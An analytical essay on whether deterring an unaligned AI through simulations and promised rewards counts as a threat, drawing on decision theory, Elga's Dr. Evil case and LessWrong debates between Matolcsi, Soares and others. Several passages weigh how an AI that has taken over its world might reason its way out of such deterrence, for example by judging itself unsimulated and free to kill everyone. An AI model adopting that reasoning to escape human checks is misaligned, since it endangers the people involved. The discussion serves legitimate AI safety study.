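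Critics of logical decision theories mention a rock that always demands $9 out of $10. An agent that takes the rock's behaviour as given will accept $1, so the rock does nine times as well as the agent. Under Samin's rule, the agent accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time, which leaves the rock with slightly less than $5 on average. The agent averages about 56 cents, so it gives up about 44 cents to limit the rock's gain.

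### Threats made for an audience

In the cases so far, threateners gained nothing by punishing someone who was sure to refuse. Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes a case where the threatener does gain. A gangster demands protection money from twenty shopkeepers. One resists, so the gangster burns down that shop, and the other nineteen now believe his threat. He may even hope that somebody will resist, because one fire could get him full payment from nineteen shopkeepers, when he might otherwise have received only reluctant partial payments from all twenty.

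This gangster would threaten a shopkeeper even if he knew the shopkeeper would refuse. His demand therefore fails the first condition, and by the refusal test it is not a threat, although almost everyone would call it one. A commenter under the post proposed nearly the reverse of this test as a definition of extortion in the post's sense. Under that definition, the extorter would benefit from making the demand even if the target were certain to resist, and even though carrying out the threat would do the extorter some harm.

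Suppose the supplier in the base game has twenty customers and must treat them all alike. Without a contract, it gets 1 from each, or 20 in total. If it signs the contract, it gets 4 from each customer who pays and 0 from each who refuses, so signing is worthwhile if at least six pay. A single customer known to refuse can't prevent the supplier from signing. That customer is sued and gets 0, while the others get 2 each. If all twenty refused, the supplier would not sign, and each customer would get 4.

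We could fix the test by applying it to the group. The supplier would not sign if it knew that all its customers would refuse, and the customers would all prefer that it hadn't signed, so the contract is a threat to the group. But the revised test no longer supports the advice to refuse, because an individual customer can recognise the threat and still lose by refusing.

*Blackmail, continued* examines populations that mix agents who follow updateless decision theory and refuse with agents who follow causal decision theory and give in. The incentive to blackmail grows as the share of refusers shrinks. With the base game's payoffs, a supplier that can't tell its customers apart signs whenever fewer than three quarters of them would refuse. Ransomware attackers are often in this position, since they can't easily find out in advance which victims will pay. The post suggests that agents facing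 a threat to the whole group should coordinate and reward whichever of them would lose least by refusing. The fewer refusers there are, the less they have to spend on these rewards.

Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, in which someone threatens to wreck a deal unless they get better terms. An audience helps an extorter, because the other victims can't get away, but hurts someone using brinkmanship, because other partners can deal with someone else. The results also depend on how many people are on each side.

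| | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| One extorter | Extortion and brinkmanship are much the same, as between the superpowers in the Cold War | Extortion is effective and hard to resist |
| Many extorters | The target has good reason to resist, like a government that won't negotiate with terrorists | Several stable patterns are possible, and behaviour is hard to predict |

A government facing many terrorist groups is in a better position to refuse than a shopkeeper facing one gangster. The government's refusals discourage other groups, and a group with only one target has no other targets to intimidate by carrying out its threat. The shopkeeper's refusal mostly gives the gangster a chance to intimidate other shopkeepers by punishing this one.

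*Iran and FDT* tests the advice never to give in to threats on Iran, which it presents as the country that comes closest to following it. It argues that Iran's position is much worse than it could have been. One country can't settle whether the advice is good, because we don't know how many more demands Iran would have faced if it had yielded. But the case differs from the two-player game in which refusing works best, because governments can't be certain of one another's policies, and a government that punishes Iran may also want to influence other countries.

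### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

A LessWrong post from May 2025, *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, uses the problem of audiences to object directly to Yudkowsky. It begins by quoting his argument that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock. He reasons that behaving like a rock is simple and takes little effort, so an agent doing worse than one should copy it.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky's version adds a third option, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. The players are programs that can read each other's code.

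One program might threaten to choose Nuke unless its opponent cooperates, while planning to defect if the opponent gives in. A naive opponent would cooperate. But nobody would have a reason to make this threat to a rock that always defects, since the rock can't change its move. Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent would rather be a rock than be able to give in to such threats. Unlike a rock, though, the agent should still respond to trades, such as moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation when it can verify that the other program will do the same.

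The post replies that a threatener may have a good reason to nuke the rock. If it spares rocks, its other victims will turn themselves into rocks, so it nukes rocks to show those victims that becoming one is no escape. The threatener has then become a kind of rock itself, one that always takes the aggressive option. The post asks whether a logical decision theorist facing such a threatener would really choose to get nuked when it could cooperate.

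Yudkowsky's argument has an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions, and this threatener is one of them. The disagreement is about how common such opponents would be, which depends on the payoffs, most of which the post leaves open. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Compared with mutual defection, the threatener gains 4 from every victim who submits and loses 101 for every rock it nukes, so it needs at least 26 submissive victims for each rock to come out ahead. It would need far fewer if carrying out the punishment hurt it less. In the base game, suing a refuser costs the supplier only 1 and each customer who pays brings in an extra 3, so one payer covers the cost of suing up to three refusers.

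### Whether refusing is itself a threat

Someone in the discussion of Yudkowsky's fiction asked whether "I will ignore all threats" is itself a threat. In the base game, the statement meets both conditions for a threat. If the customer knew that the supplier would sign the contract regardless, the customer would get 0 by refusing and 2 by paying, so it would have no reason to adopt a policy of ignoring threats. The supplier would also prefer that the customer had never adopted the policy, because the supplier gets 1 from a known refuser and 4 from a customer who pays. If both sides ignored technical threats, the supplier would sign, the customer would refuse, and each would get 0.

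The same is true of a responder in the ultimatum game who announces that they will reject any offer below half. One reply was that this announcement still allows an even split, the best result two coordinating players can expect on average, whereas a threat is an attempt to get more. Another participant concluded that Yudkowsky must be using a definition in which fair actions don't count as threats. Unlike the refusal test alone, either answer would separate the customer's refusal from the supplier's contract, provided we already know what the customer fairly owes.

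It may not yet be possible to derive the difference from a logical decision theory, as supporters of these theories might hope to do. When a commenter asked Samin whether anyone could state such a theory precisely enough to prove the outcomes he described, another replied that Yudkowsky had called this an open problem at a party about a year earlier. That account is second-hand, but nobody in the exchange produced a proof. Part of the difficulty is that an agent following functional decision theory has to work out what would happen if its own decision procedure gave a different answer, including how other agents' predictions would change, and there is no agreed way to do this.

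In one Nash equilibrium of the base game, the supplier signs and the customer has a policy of paying. In another, the supplier does not sign and the customer has a policy of refusing. The supplier prefers the outcome with a contract and the customer prefers the one without, so each would like to settle its own policy first and leave the other to adapt. A theory that recommends refusing threats has to show why two agents who can predict each other would reach the outcome the customer prefers.

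## Whether a deterrence simulation is a threat

In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, Nelson feared an AI that ignores "coercion" as a matter of policy. Such an AI might still accept a generous offer, so people who want to influence it with simulations have a reason to propose a trade instead of making a threat.

Four designs show how much depends on the terms. They differ in what the simulators do with a copy that refuses to spare humanity.

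- They torture it. In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga described a threat of this kind against a villain called Dr. Evil, and Nelson later noticed the resemblance to his own plan.
- They shut it down, as Nelson proposed.
- They give it at most a 25% chance of survival, and offer better odds to copies that behave better.
- They let it live on a server, but give ten planets to copies that spare humanity.

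David Matolcsi proposed the last two in 2024, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

### Ten planets for one

If people build a friendly superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe, Matolcsi wants them to use a small fraction of it to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that has just become able to take over its world but has not yet designed much smarter successors. If computer simulations fall short, the simulators could set aside real planets, let life evolve there until it builds an AI, and watch with tiny robots. The resulting AIs are copies only in a loose sense, because they don't have to match any particular real AI. The plan only requires that a real AI can't rule out being one of them.

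After an AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. Before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real, it must also rewrite its code so that it will never harm the humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe to use as it likes, provided it doesn't torture sentient beings. It fails if it harms the humans, or if it starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten its code. The simulators then stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

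Now consider an AI that really has taken over Earth and wants as many paperclips as possible. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in one of these simulations. Sparing humanity therefore gets it more planets on average if it thinks the probability that it is in one of them is above 1/11. If its world is real, it can still take the rest of the universe.

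The number ten is a placeholder. The AI might lose more than a planet by sparing Earth, because it may have to build its first factories somewhere less convenient and start expanding later. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would reduce the resources within its reach by at most one part in a hundred million. He would have the simulators give an AI that cares about this loss significantly more than it expects to lose. He would also reduce the amount in proportion to the number of people the AI kills while taking over.

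Some AIs would have little use for ten planets, because they care only about their own survival, their reward signal or a large but finite task. Matolcsi offers these AIs a chance of surviving or finishing the task:

- 100% if the AI builds a successor that is aligned with humanity and hands over power to it. The successor may contain a safeguard that protects the original AI.
- 50% if the AI only spares the humans.
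- At most 25% if it harms them unnecessarily.

To avoid rewarding takeovers, he adds that an AI that lets its makers train it to be aligned should get at least as much as one that takes over and then hands over power.

In a footnote to the 25% figure, Matolcsi says he wants the AI to profit from being alive whatever it does, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the bargaining isn't "categorized as threats for decision theory purposes". The server has the same purpose in the main plan. Nate Soares had criticized such schemes in an earlier post, and Matolcsi agrees with him that simulators should not threaten AIs with torture, mainly because it would be wrong, though he grants that a smart AI might ignore the threat anyway. He doesn't see how his own offer could count as a threat, since AIs with most goals would probably be glad that the simulated versions existed, and even those that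 refuse could have a safe retirement.

### The four designs under the four definitions

The verdicts often depend on where we take the plan to begin and on what the AI values.

| What happens to a copy that refuses | Schelling's definition | Would the simulators want to do it when the time comes? | Comparison with a baseline | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | Threat | No | Threat on any plausible baseline | Threat to an AI that cares what its copies experience |
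| Shutdown (Nelson) | Warning if the copy is already running; threat if running it is part of the penalty | Yes, but they would not want to start the copy | Not a threat compared with never existing; threat compared with being left running | Threat to an AI that wants to finish its calculation itself; not a threat to one that wants it done in as many possible futures as it can |
| At most 25% survival (Matolcsi) | As for shutdown, with a promise of better odds | As for shutdown | As for shutdown | Threat to an AI that averages survival over its copies; not a threat to one that adds it up |
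| A server but no planets (Matolcsi) | Not a threat, but part of a promise | Yes, but they would not want to pay the copies that comply | Not a threat compared with never existing | Threat to an AI that averages its experiences over its copies; not a threat to one that wants paperclips |

Once humanity is safe, torturing a copy would leave the simulators worse off. Saying they will do it is therefore a threat in Schelling's sense, but by Selten's standard it is a bluff unless they have bound themselves to carry it out.

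Shutting down a copy is different because it saves computing power. Once Nelson's copy has defied them, the simulators would willingly shut it down, so a message to the copy at that point would be only a warning. But they would rather not have run the copy at all. Counting the decision to run it, Nelson's scheme is a threat, and it is credible only if something commits them to starting the simulation. The same applies to the 25% terms, except that the simulators would also have to commit to keeping some of the copies running.

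In the main plan, the simulators would prefer to keep their planets, so the payment requires a commitment. Matolcsi expects this to be difficult. He writes that after a million safe years the trade might look like an obviously bad deal to him, so he would like to bind his future self now. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, replied that nothing people do today could bind them. He compared such a vow to a child's promise to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep this promise if it cost only one part in a hundred million of the fortune. In Schelling's terms, they were arguing about whether a promise is credible.

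### Whether a copy can complain that it exists

Matolcsi's ethical rule for simulations is that everyone the simulators create should eventually be happy to have been created. A copy treated this way is better off than if it had never existed. If never having existed is the baseline, even a 25% chance of survival is an offer rather than a threat.

If the baseline is never having existed, simulators could create a copy, give it a pleasant week and then demand that it obey or be deleted. This would not count as a threat, because the copy would still have gained a week. But parents who tell a child to obey or be thrown out are making a threat, even though the child would not exist without them. Most people judge what parents may do by what they owe a child who already exists, and we could judge simulators the same way.

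If we compare a refusing copy with one that the simulators leave running, both shutdown and a 75% risk of shutdown are threats. By the same comparison, the server is not a threat if the copy merely wants to keep running, but it is if the copy wants to keep ruling its simulated world. If we use a moral baseline and compare the copy's situation with what it is owed, shutdown may not be a threat. Matolcsi thinks that simulators have obligations even to AIs that refuse, but that these may not include eternal life. On his view, they could therefore shut down a copy that has had a worthwhile life without leaving it worse off than it ought to be.

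The simulators' usual behavior can also change the baseline. Matolcsi imagines an AI that creates a miserable being to test whether it is in a simulation, reasoning that kind simulators would intervene. He says he would not punish this AI, but he might withhold the server that he would usually give an AI out of generosity. But once AIs expect a server, withholding it leaves them worse off than in the normal course of events, which was one of Nozick's baselines.

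Some AIs might be harmed just by existing. Matolcsi considers one that is always miserable but doesn't want to be shut down, because it still wants to turn the universe into paperclips. He would refuse to simulate it, and he thinks such an AI might see the creation of miserable copies as a threat and not give in. The drawback of refusing is that if an AI like this arose in reality, it could reason that no decent simulator would have created it, conclude that its world is real, and feel free to kill everyone.

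All of this takes the copy's point of view. But the simulators want to influence an AI that has really taken over its world. Without the simulations, that AI would still have existed, and it could have been sure of keeping what it took. Since neither the copy nor the real AI can tell which one it is, we can't settle what counts as a loss until we know how the AI weighs the two cases.

### Soares's reply

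Soares answered in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* by distinguishing two kinds of AI. One cares about the world outside its senses, such as how many paperclips really exist. The other cares about its experiences and gives more weight to those that more of its copies have.

He argued that the number of copies makes no difference to an AI that cares about the outside world. In his example, humanity survives in only a billionth of all branches of reality, but the survivors simulate the AI a trillion times, so the copies outnumber the original by 1,000 to 1. The AI could still fill more of reality with what it wants by taking the universe in front of it than by accepting a small reward in a billionth of reality.

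Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for one planet, not the whole universe. Soares accepted the correction but still held that running the simulations achieved nothing. He thought the part of the plan that might work was surviving humans paying an AI to spare people elsewhere, though he doubted that they could afford it. Later in the discussion he described how a civilization could make the trade openly. Instead of hiding and giving an AI two stars if it has given its makers one, the civilization could buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers another. The result is the same, and nobody would call that a threat. So for AIs of this kind, Soares and Matolcsi disagree about the price but not about whether the offer is a threat.

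Soares called the plan a threat, in the technical sense, to an AI that weighs its experiences across copies. His reasons were that the simulators would have no reason to make the proposal if the AI were the sort to refuse, and that the AI's experiences would be better overall if they had never made it. He thought a sane AI would therefore ignore it. He added that if the plan only works on an AI that is foolish in just the right way, the main task is making it foolish in that way. Greenblatt agreed that simulating such an AI could be a threat, but he still expected that people could reach a deal with AIs that are happy to be simulated as long as they get, say, a millionth of the universe.

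Matolcsi replied with a story about two AIs. One wants paperclips and lives in the real world, while the other wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation run by aliens. God tells both that exactly one of them is in a simulation. If that one gives up a simulated planet, it will receive ten real ones, but the other will get nothing for giving up a planet. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet. He said this isn't a threat, because he is bargaining with AIs that want paperclips or corkscrews and never threatens to destroy either.

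This answers Soares's objection to the main plan by leaving out AIs that care about their own experiences. It doesn't work for the graded survival odds, which Matolcsi designed for AIs that care about things like their own survival. In another comment, he conceded that this part of the plan relies on the AI not following updateless decision theory and will probably fail.

### Averages and totals

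Soares's conclusion about experiences also depends on how the AI combines them. Suppose that one in five AIs with the same policy is real and the rest are copies, and that the real one survives whatever it does. Matolcsi's survival odds then give these results.

| What the AIs do | Average chance of survival | Expected number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, if nobody runs simulations | 1 | 1 |
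| Harm the humans | 0.4 | 2 |
| Spare the humans | 0.6 | 3 |
| Hand over power to an aligned successor | 1 | 5 |

An AI that wants the highest average would prefer that nobody ran the simulations, because at best they leave its chance of survival unchanged, and even then it has to hand over the world. The simulators also would not simulate an AI known to refuse, so the simulations meet both conditions of the refusal test for a threat. The same terms are an offer to an AI that wants as many survivors as possible. It would welcome the simulations even if it always refused, because they add an expected survivor.

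Nelson's shutdown gives a similar result. If his rogue AI wants the digits of C calculated in as many possible futures as it can, the promise doesn't make it worse off. It still gets C in the future where it is real if it refuses, and complying also gets it C in the future where people build a friendly AI. But the shutdown is a threat to an AI that takes its own existence as given and considers how likely *it* is to finish C, because that AI was certain of success before the promise and is now in doubt.

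Updateless decision theory supports the first view, because an agent following the theory chooses its policy as if it didn't yet know which future it was in. So an AI that followed such a theory might have no grounds for calling Nelson's original scheme a threat, even though the refusal test comes largely from supporters of these theories.

James Faville made a related argument in the same thread, while discussing a kind of insurance in which civilizations that survive would help those that don't. He thought that agents would readily trade with others that turn out not to exist, provided that these had some chance of existing when judged with less information. The other side would have to offer terms good enough to make up for the risk of giving something and getting nothing back, but he expected this to happen often. An agent that reasons this way would judge Nelson's promise by its effect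 on both possible futures, and would care little that one copy ends up with nothing.

Faville's comments also suggest why an AI might care more about its copies than this. He wrote that people thinking egoistically are free to identify only with conscious instances of themselves, but that from an impartial standpoint what matters is how their reasoning influences the world. He also gave higher priority to reducing the share of his counterparts in terrible circumstances than to increasing the share in very good ones. An AI with that priority would regard the torture of defiant copies as a threat, however well the simulators treated the others.

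AIs that seek reward for its own sake are probably an example of the kind that worried Soares. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in 2026 that people or other AIs might commit to simulating such reward-seekers to influence them. It also described another method, in which developers promise to reward the real AI long after it has acted, perhaps on the judgement of a superintelligence. This method requires no copies, so it can't lower the AI's average by creating ones that do badly. If it only adds rewards, the AI has less reason to wish that nobody had proposed it. A promise to punish the AI long afterwards would still be an ordinary threat.

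### Copies of AIs that refuse

All four designs initially seem to meet the first condition of the refusal test, because simulators who want to change an AI's behaviour gain nothing by simulating an AI that won't change it.

However, the simulators may have to run a copy of an AI to find out what it would do. Matolcsi thought it about 50% likely that people would need some kind of simulation to learn which AIs would leave humans alive. The proposal may still meet the refusal test, which depends on what the simulators would do if they already knew how the AI would act. But a policy of refusing would protect an AI less, because the simulators would discover the policy only after creating the copies. With four copies for every real AI, a refuser would have an average survival chance of 0.4 under Matolcsi's terms, compared with 0.6 if it spared the humans.

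Greenblatt suggested that simulators could use predictions that don't involve running the AI, which would also avoid creating sentient copies. A civilization can predict that a paperclip maximizer would have spared its makers, and then build paperclips on ten planets, without running the AI. Only designs that depend on what happens to a copy, such as torturing it or shutting it down, need the copy to exist.

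Simulators who rely on punishment also have a reason to run copies of AIs they know will refuse. If they skipped them, an AI that was sure it would refuse could conclude that it was not a copy and refuse safely. To keep such an AI in doubt, the simulators would have to run and punish some refusers. A policy of doing so even when they know an AI will refuse would no longer meet the refusal test, even if the punishment were torture. As with the gangster and his shopkeepers, the test can classify the plan as a threat only if we apply it to all the AIs together.

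### Tampering with a copy's reasoning

A real AI might calculate that humanity had almost no chance of building a friendly superintelligence, and so conclude that nobody is simulating it. Matolcsi suggested several ways to prevent this. One is for the simulators to interfere with a copy's thinking so that it wrongly believes humanity's chance was tiny. A real AI that reached the same conclusion then couldn't trust its own calculation. Matolcsi was unsure whether it would be ethical to tamper with a mind in this way, and he thought the plan could work without it.

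Soares replied to another commenter that it would be hard to fool a superintelligence about its place in reality without intercepting many of its internal checks. He said doing so would strain the possibility of trade and that it "flirts with being a technical-threat".

The refusal test supports him. The simulators would tamper with copies only because they expected this to change how real AIs behave, and a real AI, even one that wants only paperclips, would prefer that nobody had given it a reason to distrust its own reasoning. Suppose its calculation is correct and nobody is simulating it. Because of the tampering, it gives up a planet it would otherwise have kept, and it gets nothing back in any world where its reasoning was sound.

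Other participants objected to deception more generally. Greenblatt had defended the main plan as a trade that gives the AI more resources on average. A commenter answered that the simulators know much more than the AI, like someone who tosses a coin, looks at it and then offers you a bet on heads at 99 to 1. The comparison is weaker if the terms are public and fixed before anyone knows who will win. A copy that accepts does get ten planets, so the simulators are not using their knowledge to avoid handing over what they offered. But if they can also decide what the AI will believe about its chances, they in effect choose both the odds and the stakes.

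Another participant warned that fooling young superintelligences would probably lead older ones to retaliate. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't trying to make AIs act against their own interests. He wanted many simulations so that an AI that cared little about abstract arguments for trade between possible worlds would still accept the deal. That defence applies to convincing scenery, since an AI that sees through it can still get its planets by complying, but not to tampering, which works by making a correct calculation look unreliable.

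## Whether an agent unsure if it is simulated has reason to comply

A simulation can influence an AI only if the AI thinks it might be the simulated copy and cares about what would happen if it were. Classifying the simulation as a threat or an offer does not show whether either condition is met.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga imagined a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth with a bomb from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false messages, writes to him that it has just created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. The Force will torture Dup if he doesn't surrender within ten minutes and treat him well if he does.

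Dr. Evil could decide that he might be Dup, and surrender because his plans aren't worth the risk of torture. Or he could remain certain that he is Dr. Evil, since he remembers being Dr. Evil, and conclude that what happens to Dup gives him no reason to surrender.

Elga thought only the first line of reasoning was correct. He compared it with the case of O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier awakening, but he can't infer the time from that, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, Dr. Evil can't use his memories of growing up as a young mastermind to rule out being Dup, because Dup has them too.

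Elga used *centered worlds* to work out how uncertain Dr. Evil should be. A centered world is a possible world together with a particular person and time in it. Two centered worlds are *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres can't tell their situations apart. According to Elga's principle of indifference, a person should give similar centered worlds equal credence, or degree of belief. Dr. Evil should therefore think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or Dup, and surrender.

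### The argument for equal credence

Elga tried to prove the principle with a thought experiment about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. In the morning, Al and his duplicate wake in states that neither can tell apart.

Suppose Al wakes with credence *a* that he is Al. The coin had no effect on the duplication, so learning who he is wouldn't tell him how it landed. His credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al is therefore 0.1*a*, and his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate is 0.9(1 − *a*).

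Elga then changed the story so that only one man wakes. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. His credence in heads should then be

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

Elga argued that waking up gives Al no information about the coin, so this probability must still be 10%. It equals 10% only if *a* is one half, as the principle requires.

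*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) argues that Elga's reasoning is circular. If Al starts 90% confident that he is Al, the formula gives a 50% credence in heads, so waking up tells him something about the coin. His credence stays at 10% only if he already considers the two identities equally likely, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga argued in defence that a man who trusts his memories here would announce with relief that he had made it, even if he were the duplicate. This shows that such confidence can mislead, but not that it is inconsistent.

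Azhar and colleagues still consider equal credence a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either identity, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. Their reply therefore does little to weaken deterrence, since it means only that an AI could confidently believe it was the original without contradicting itself.

Elga was uneasy about the result because it meant the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences matching his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. On reading the message, he would then think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could have prepared thousands of brains to be tortured if they didn't surrender, and Dr. Evil could have responded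 with millions more of his own. On his blog in 2007, Nelson guessed that Elga himself wouldn't really give in, but admitted that nobody could test this.

### Originals and copies in different worlds

Elga's principle covers only people in the same possible world. He called it absurd to extend it to all situations that feel the same, because you would then have to think you were as likely as not to be a brain in a vat in a very different world.

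In Nelson's scheme, the real rogue AI and its copy belong to different possible futures, so the principle doesn't apply directly. Nelson's story about Alice and Bob doesn't need the principle, because a fair coin decides whether AIXI is real or simulated. AIXI should therefore think it is 50% likely to be simulated, far more than the one in a thousand that Nelson's payoffs require.

It is less clear how confident AIXI should be that it is simulated if Alice runs a thousand copies. Philosophers discuss a similar question as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering any earlier awakening. They disagree about whether the sleeper, on waking, should think tails more likely because of the extra awakening. If not, then by the same reasoning AIXI's credence that it is simulated stays at one half however many copies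 Alice runs.

Elga's principle applies when originals and copies share one universe, but Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that rationality requires it. In one example, scientists make five copies of a person, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and keep them in comas for a year, feeding each in proportion to its number. When they wake, each copy bets on what its number is before it can find out how heavy it is. If the copies want as many of them as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, because two of the five will be right. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should all bet on 10. No experiment could show which bet is correct, because the answer depends only on how much they care about each copy.

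Adlam concludes that credences of this kind only describe how much an agent cares about each of its possible selves. On this view, it follows that you are probably in a simulation only if you care equally about all the copies. Simulators who want to deter an AI therefore can't rely solely on outnumbering the real one, and also need to know what it values.

### Counting the copies

In a 2024 example by Matolcsi, half of all civilizations succeed in building an AI aligned with them, and each of these later runs two simulations of a civilization that failed. A young AI has just taken over its world and knows only these facts. Out of 1,000 civilizations, 500 fail, so there are 500 real AIs in its position. The other 500 run 1,000 simulations, so there are also 1,000 simulated AIs in that position. The AI should therefore have credence 1,000/1,500, or 2/3, that it is simulated.

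Under the main plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a copy that spares humanity gets ten real planets, while a real AI that does so loses one. An AI that assigns a 2/3 probability to being a copy therefore expects to gain 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 1, or about 6.3 planets, by complying.

This assumes that every surviving civilization runs the simulations. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could commit to running them. Another commenter replied that a young AI couldn't know either, and might put the chance at one half. The next table shows how the expected gain falls as fewer survivors run the simulations.

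| Share of survivors that run two copies each | Copies | Real AIs | Credence in being a copy | Expected gain from complying, in planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 2/3 | 6.3 |
| Half | 500 | 500 | 1/2 | 4.5 |
| One in twenty | 50 | 500 | 1/11 | 0 |

The AI could also doubt that half of all civilizations succeed. If a fraction *f* succeed and each runs *k* copies, complying is the better choice when 10*fk* is greater than 1 − *f*. With two copies each, this requires *f* to be above 1/21, or about 5%. If only one civilization in a million succeeds, each must run about 100,000 copies and be ready to give up a million planets.

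If the AI simply adds up planets, the survivors could just as well run one copy and offer it all one million planets. Matolcsi accepted this but still wanted many copies in case the AI didn't calculate this way.

### Discounting what happens in a simulation

In the 2010 LessWrong discussion of Nelson's scheme, one commenter said they would answer a threat to torture a simulation of them with "Bring on the torture!" They reasoned that the torture couldn't affect them if they were real, and that if they were simulated, they would willingly suffer for the sake of the original, whose world was the one that mattered.

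Another participant turned this into a rule in which the agent multiplies its simulated payoff by a small number, such as 0.001, before adding it to its real payoff. The rule resembles the way people discount future benefits. In Adlam's terms, it is a decision to care much less about some of one's possible selves, so simulating more copies won't show that the decision is mistaken.

Applied to Nelson's AIXI, the rule compares a loss of 0.001 from being decent if the AI is real with a gain of 0.999 if it is simulated. If the AI thinks the two are equally likely and multiplies simulated rewards by *d*, decency is better when 0.999*d* is greater than 0.001, so *d* must be above 1/999. A factor of 0.001 is slightly too small. If the AI had credence 2/3 that it was simulated, the threshold would halve, and a factor of 0.001 would no longer make it ruthless. So even a severe discount defeats the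 scheme only if the AI has something substantial to lose by complying.

A third commenter pointed out that the rule doesn't fit Nelson's original rogue AI, which values the digits of C just as much if a simulation produces them. The first commenter agreed, but called the example contrived and thought few rogue AIs would have such a goal.

### Goals that a simulation cannot satisfy

An AI that wants real paperclips has nothing to gain from simulated ones, as critics said in 2010. Matolcsi's plan avoids this problem by offering the AI planets outside the simulation. But the AI must then believe that there is an outside world and that the simulators will give it the planets there.

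An AI with other goals is harder to reward. Nelson's 2007 list of possible failures includes an AI whose goals refer explicitly to things "outside any simulation". It might still respond to a reward in the real universe, but not to better treatment of its copy. Matolcsi worried more about an AI that wants something particular from the humans in its own world. It might lose interest if it learned that they were actors or unconscious imitations, or it might want to do something to them that the simulators could not allow.

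In these cases, Matolcsi would look for a substitute that the AI valued as much. For example, if the AI most enjoyed hunting foxes, he might offer it thirty planets instead of ten if it hunted robot foxes that feel nothing. He admitted that some AIs might accept no tolerable substitute. Such an AI could expect to get nothing it wanted by complying, even if it were a copy, so it would have no reason to spare anyone.

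### Too many possible AIs

Another objection in 2010 was that nobody could simulate every rogue AI that might have existed. One AI might want to find large Mersenne primes, another to compute the digits of pi, and a third to compute some constant that interests only a few mathematicians. A second commenter answered that a random sample would be enough if it roughly matched the AIs people might really have built. The critic replied that with so many possible goals, an AI with any particular goal should still think it unlikely that anyone had simulated it.

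The reply does not account for the fact that any particular goal is also rare among real AIs. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely goals and 1,000 real AIs, so each goal belongs to one real AI on average. If the simulators draw 2,000 AIs at random from the same list, each goal will also belong to two copies on average. An AI that knows its own goal should therefore still have credence 2/3 that it is a copy, the same as if all AIs wanted paperclips.

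Matolcsi made the same point when Soares objected that survivors would have trouble working out what had killed the others. The variety of goals doesn't matter as long as the sample includes them in roughly the right proportions. But if the simulators guess badly, they may give most of their planets to AIs that nobody would have built.

### The entropy argument

Soares developed this worry into a more technical argument. He and Matolcsi were discussing the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality keeps splitting into branches and humanity might survive in some but not others. Survivors in one branch don't know exactly which AIs took over in others, so they have to choose from a range of possibilities. Soares measured this range by its *entropy*, *N*, in bits. Each bit doubles the number of equally plausible candidates, so 20 bits allow about a million and 40 bits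 about a trillion.

Soares argued that an AI that gives probability *p* to being in an ordinary branch should give only about *p* × 2^(−*N*) to being one particular simulation out of all those the survivors could have run. To offset this, the survivors would have to simulate about 2^*N* AIs, and they wouldn't have the resources to give each one ten planets.

He compared the survivors' task with reconstructing the history of a gas that started in one corner of a chamber long ago and has since spread out. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the gas particles, but much harder to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards, as the real arrangement would. Similarly, the survivors could easily invent a plausible world with a rogue AI, but almost none of their inventions would match a branch that really existed.

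Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant. It might observe that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its makers have two eyes. If it can't tell which such facts are typical of real worlds, it would find each as surprising in a real world as in a simulated one. The facts therefore give it no reason to change the 2/3 probability it began with.

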